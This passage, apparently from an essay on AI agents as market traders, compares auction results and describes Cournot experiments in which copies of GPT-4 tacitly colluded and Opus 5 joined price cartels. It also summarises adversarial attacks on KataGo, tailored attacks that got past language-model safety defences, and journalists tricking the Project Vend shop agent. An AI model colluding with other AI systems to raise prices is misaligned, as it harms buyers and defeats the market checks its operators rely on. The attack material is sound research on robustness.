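| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
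| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |

Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Mini, improved steadily in the way people do. The larger GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents improved their offers one cent at a time. They rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. More time might have helped, but traders still miss opportunities when a market takes longer to find the right price.

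This result counts against the idea that competition and feedback are enough to correct a trader's mistakes. Gode and Sunder's programs, which made random offers and learned nothing, captured almost all the available gains in a similar auction. Their advantage over GPT-5.4 was that they didn't hold out for a better price.

However, holding out is not necessarily incoherent. The agents' instructions were to maximise their profit, but did not specify how to weigh a bigger profit against the risk of not trading at all. An agent could rank every outcome consistently and still misjudge how long it can wait without losing the trade.

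The outcome can also depend on who the competitors are. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had models run firms that decided how much to produce and how much to invest in reducing their costs. The price fell as total production rose. The researchers compared the results with the Nash equilibrium, in which no firm could earn more by changing only its own decisions.

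Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they produce. In equilibrium, each makes 4 units, the price is $4, and each earns $16. If each made only 3 units, the price would be $6 and each would earn $18. But either firm could then raise its earnings to $20.25 by making 4.5 units while the other still made 3, so the arrangement lasts only if neither firm does this.

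GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs against an opponent that always played the equilibrium strategy, and in all three against one that always made the most profitable response to the previous round. But when two copies of GPT-4 played each other, they cut production, sometimes to about half the equilibrium level. In nine runs, prices ranged from about 10% above the equilibrium price to more than double it, and both firms usually earned more than in equilibrium.

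Deshpande and Jacobson interpret this as tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. They point out that the models were not generally bad at the task, since they kept making nearly optimal investments. If both firms had switched to best responses to each other, they would have reached the equilibrium in about three rounds.

That shows the models could reach the equilibrium, but not that they had avoided it on purpose, because an opponent that settles down quickly is easier to learn about than another model that is still experimenting. More generally, high prices are usually taken as a sign of collusion because traders who aren't colluding should end up at the competitive price, but Struski and colleagues found that their AI traders often failed to reach it.

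In a market with five firms, Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest with programs that always made the best response. The price fell almost to the equilibrium level, although the other three firms still used GPT-4. So competition disciplined the models when their main competitors took every opportunity to profit, but not when those competitors were other copies of GPT-4.

Newer models also differ in how willing they are to collude. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. The change came with a new model version, and there is no sign that market losses caused it. The change also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is more coherent, because a perfectly consistent profit-maximiser might join a cartel whenever it expected the others to keep the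 agreement.

### Repair under attack in Go

Few of these agents have gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, but Go programs have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary against KataGo. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against. Human experts learned to use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

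The following year, Tseng and colleagues found that retraining KataGo stopped the known attacks but not new ones. They also rebuilt the program around a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was the problem, but a new adversary beat that version too.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to stop people from tricking models into breaking their rules or following hidden instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

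Project Vend followed a similar course on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's employees had lost interest in tricking Claudius by the time journalists arrived with new ideas and emptied the shop. So when exploitation stops after a repair, it may be only because the same attackers have stopped trying.

But KataGo's mistakes were failures of skill, not of preference. Its developers also trained it on the attacks, so the losses directly changed the program. A deployed shopping agent may lose $2 in the same way thousands of times without anyone training its model on those losses.

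An operator could also use a simple defence against money pumps that isn't available in Go. However a trader disguises the steps, a money pump leaves the agent with what it had at the start and less money. The operator could record what the agent owns and block any trade that would produce this result, without changing the agent's preferences. The check would need some exceptions, because it would also stop a traveller from paying to fly home from Paris, which returns them to where they started with less money.
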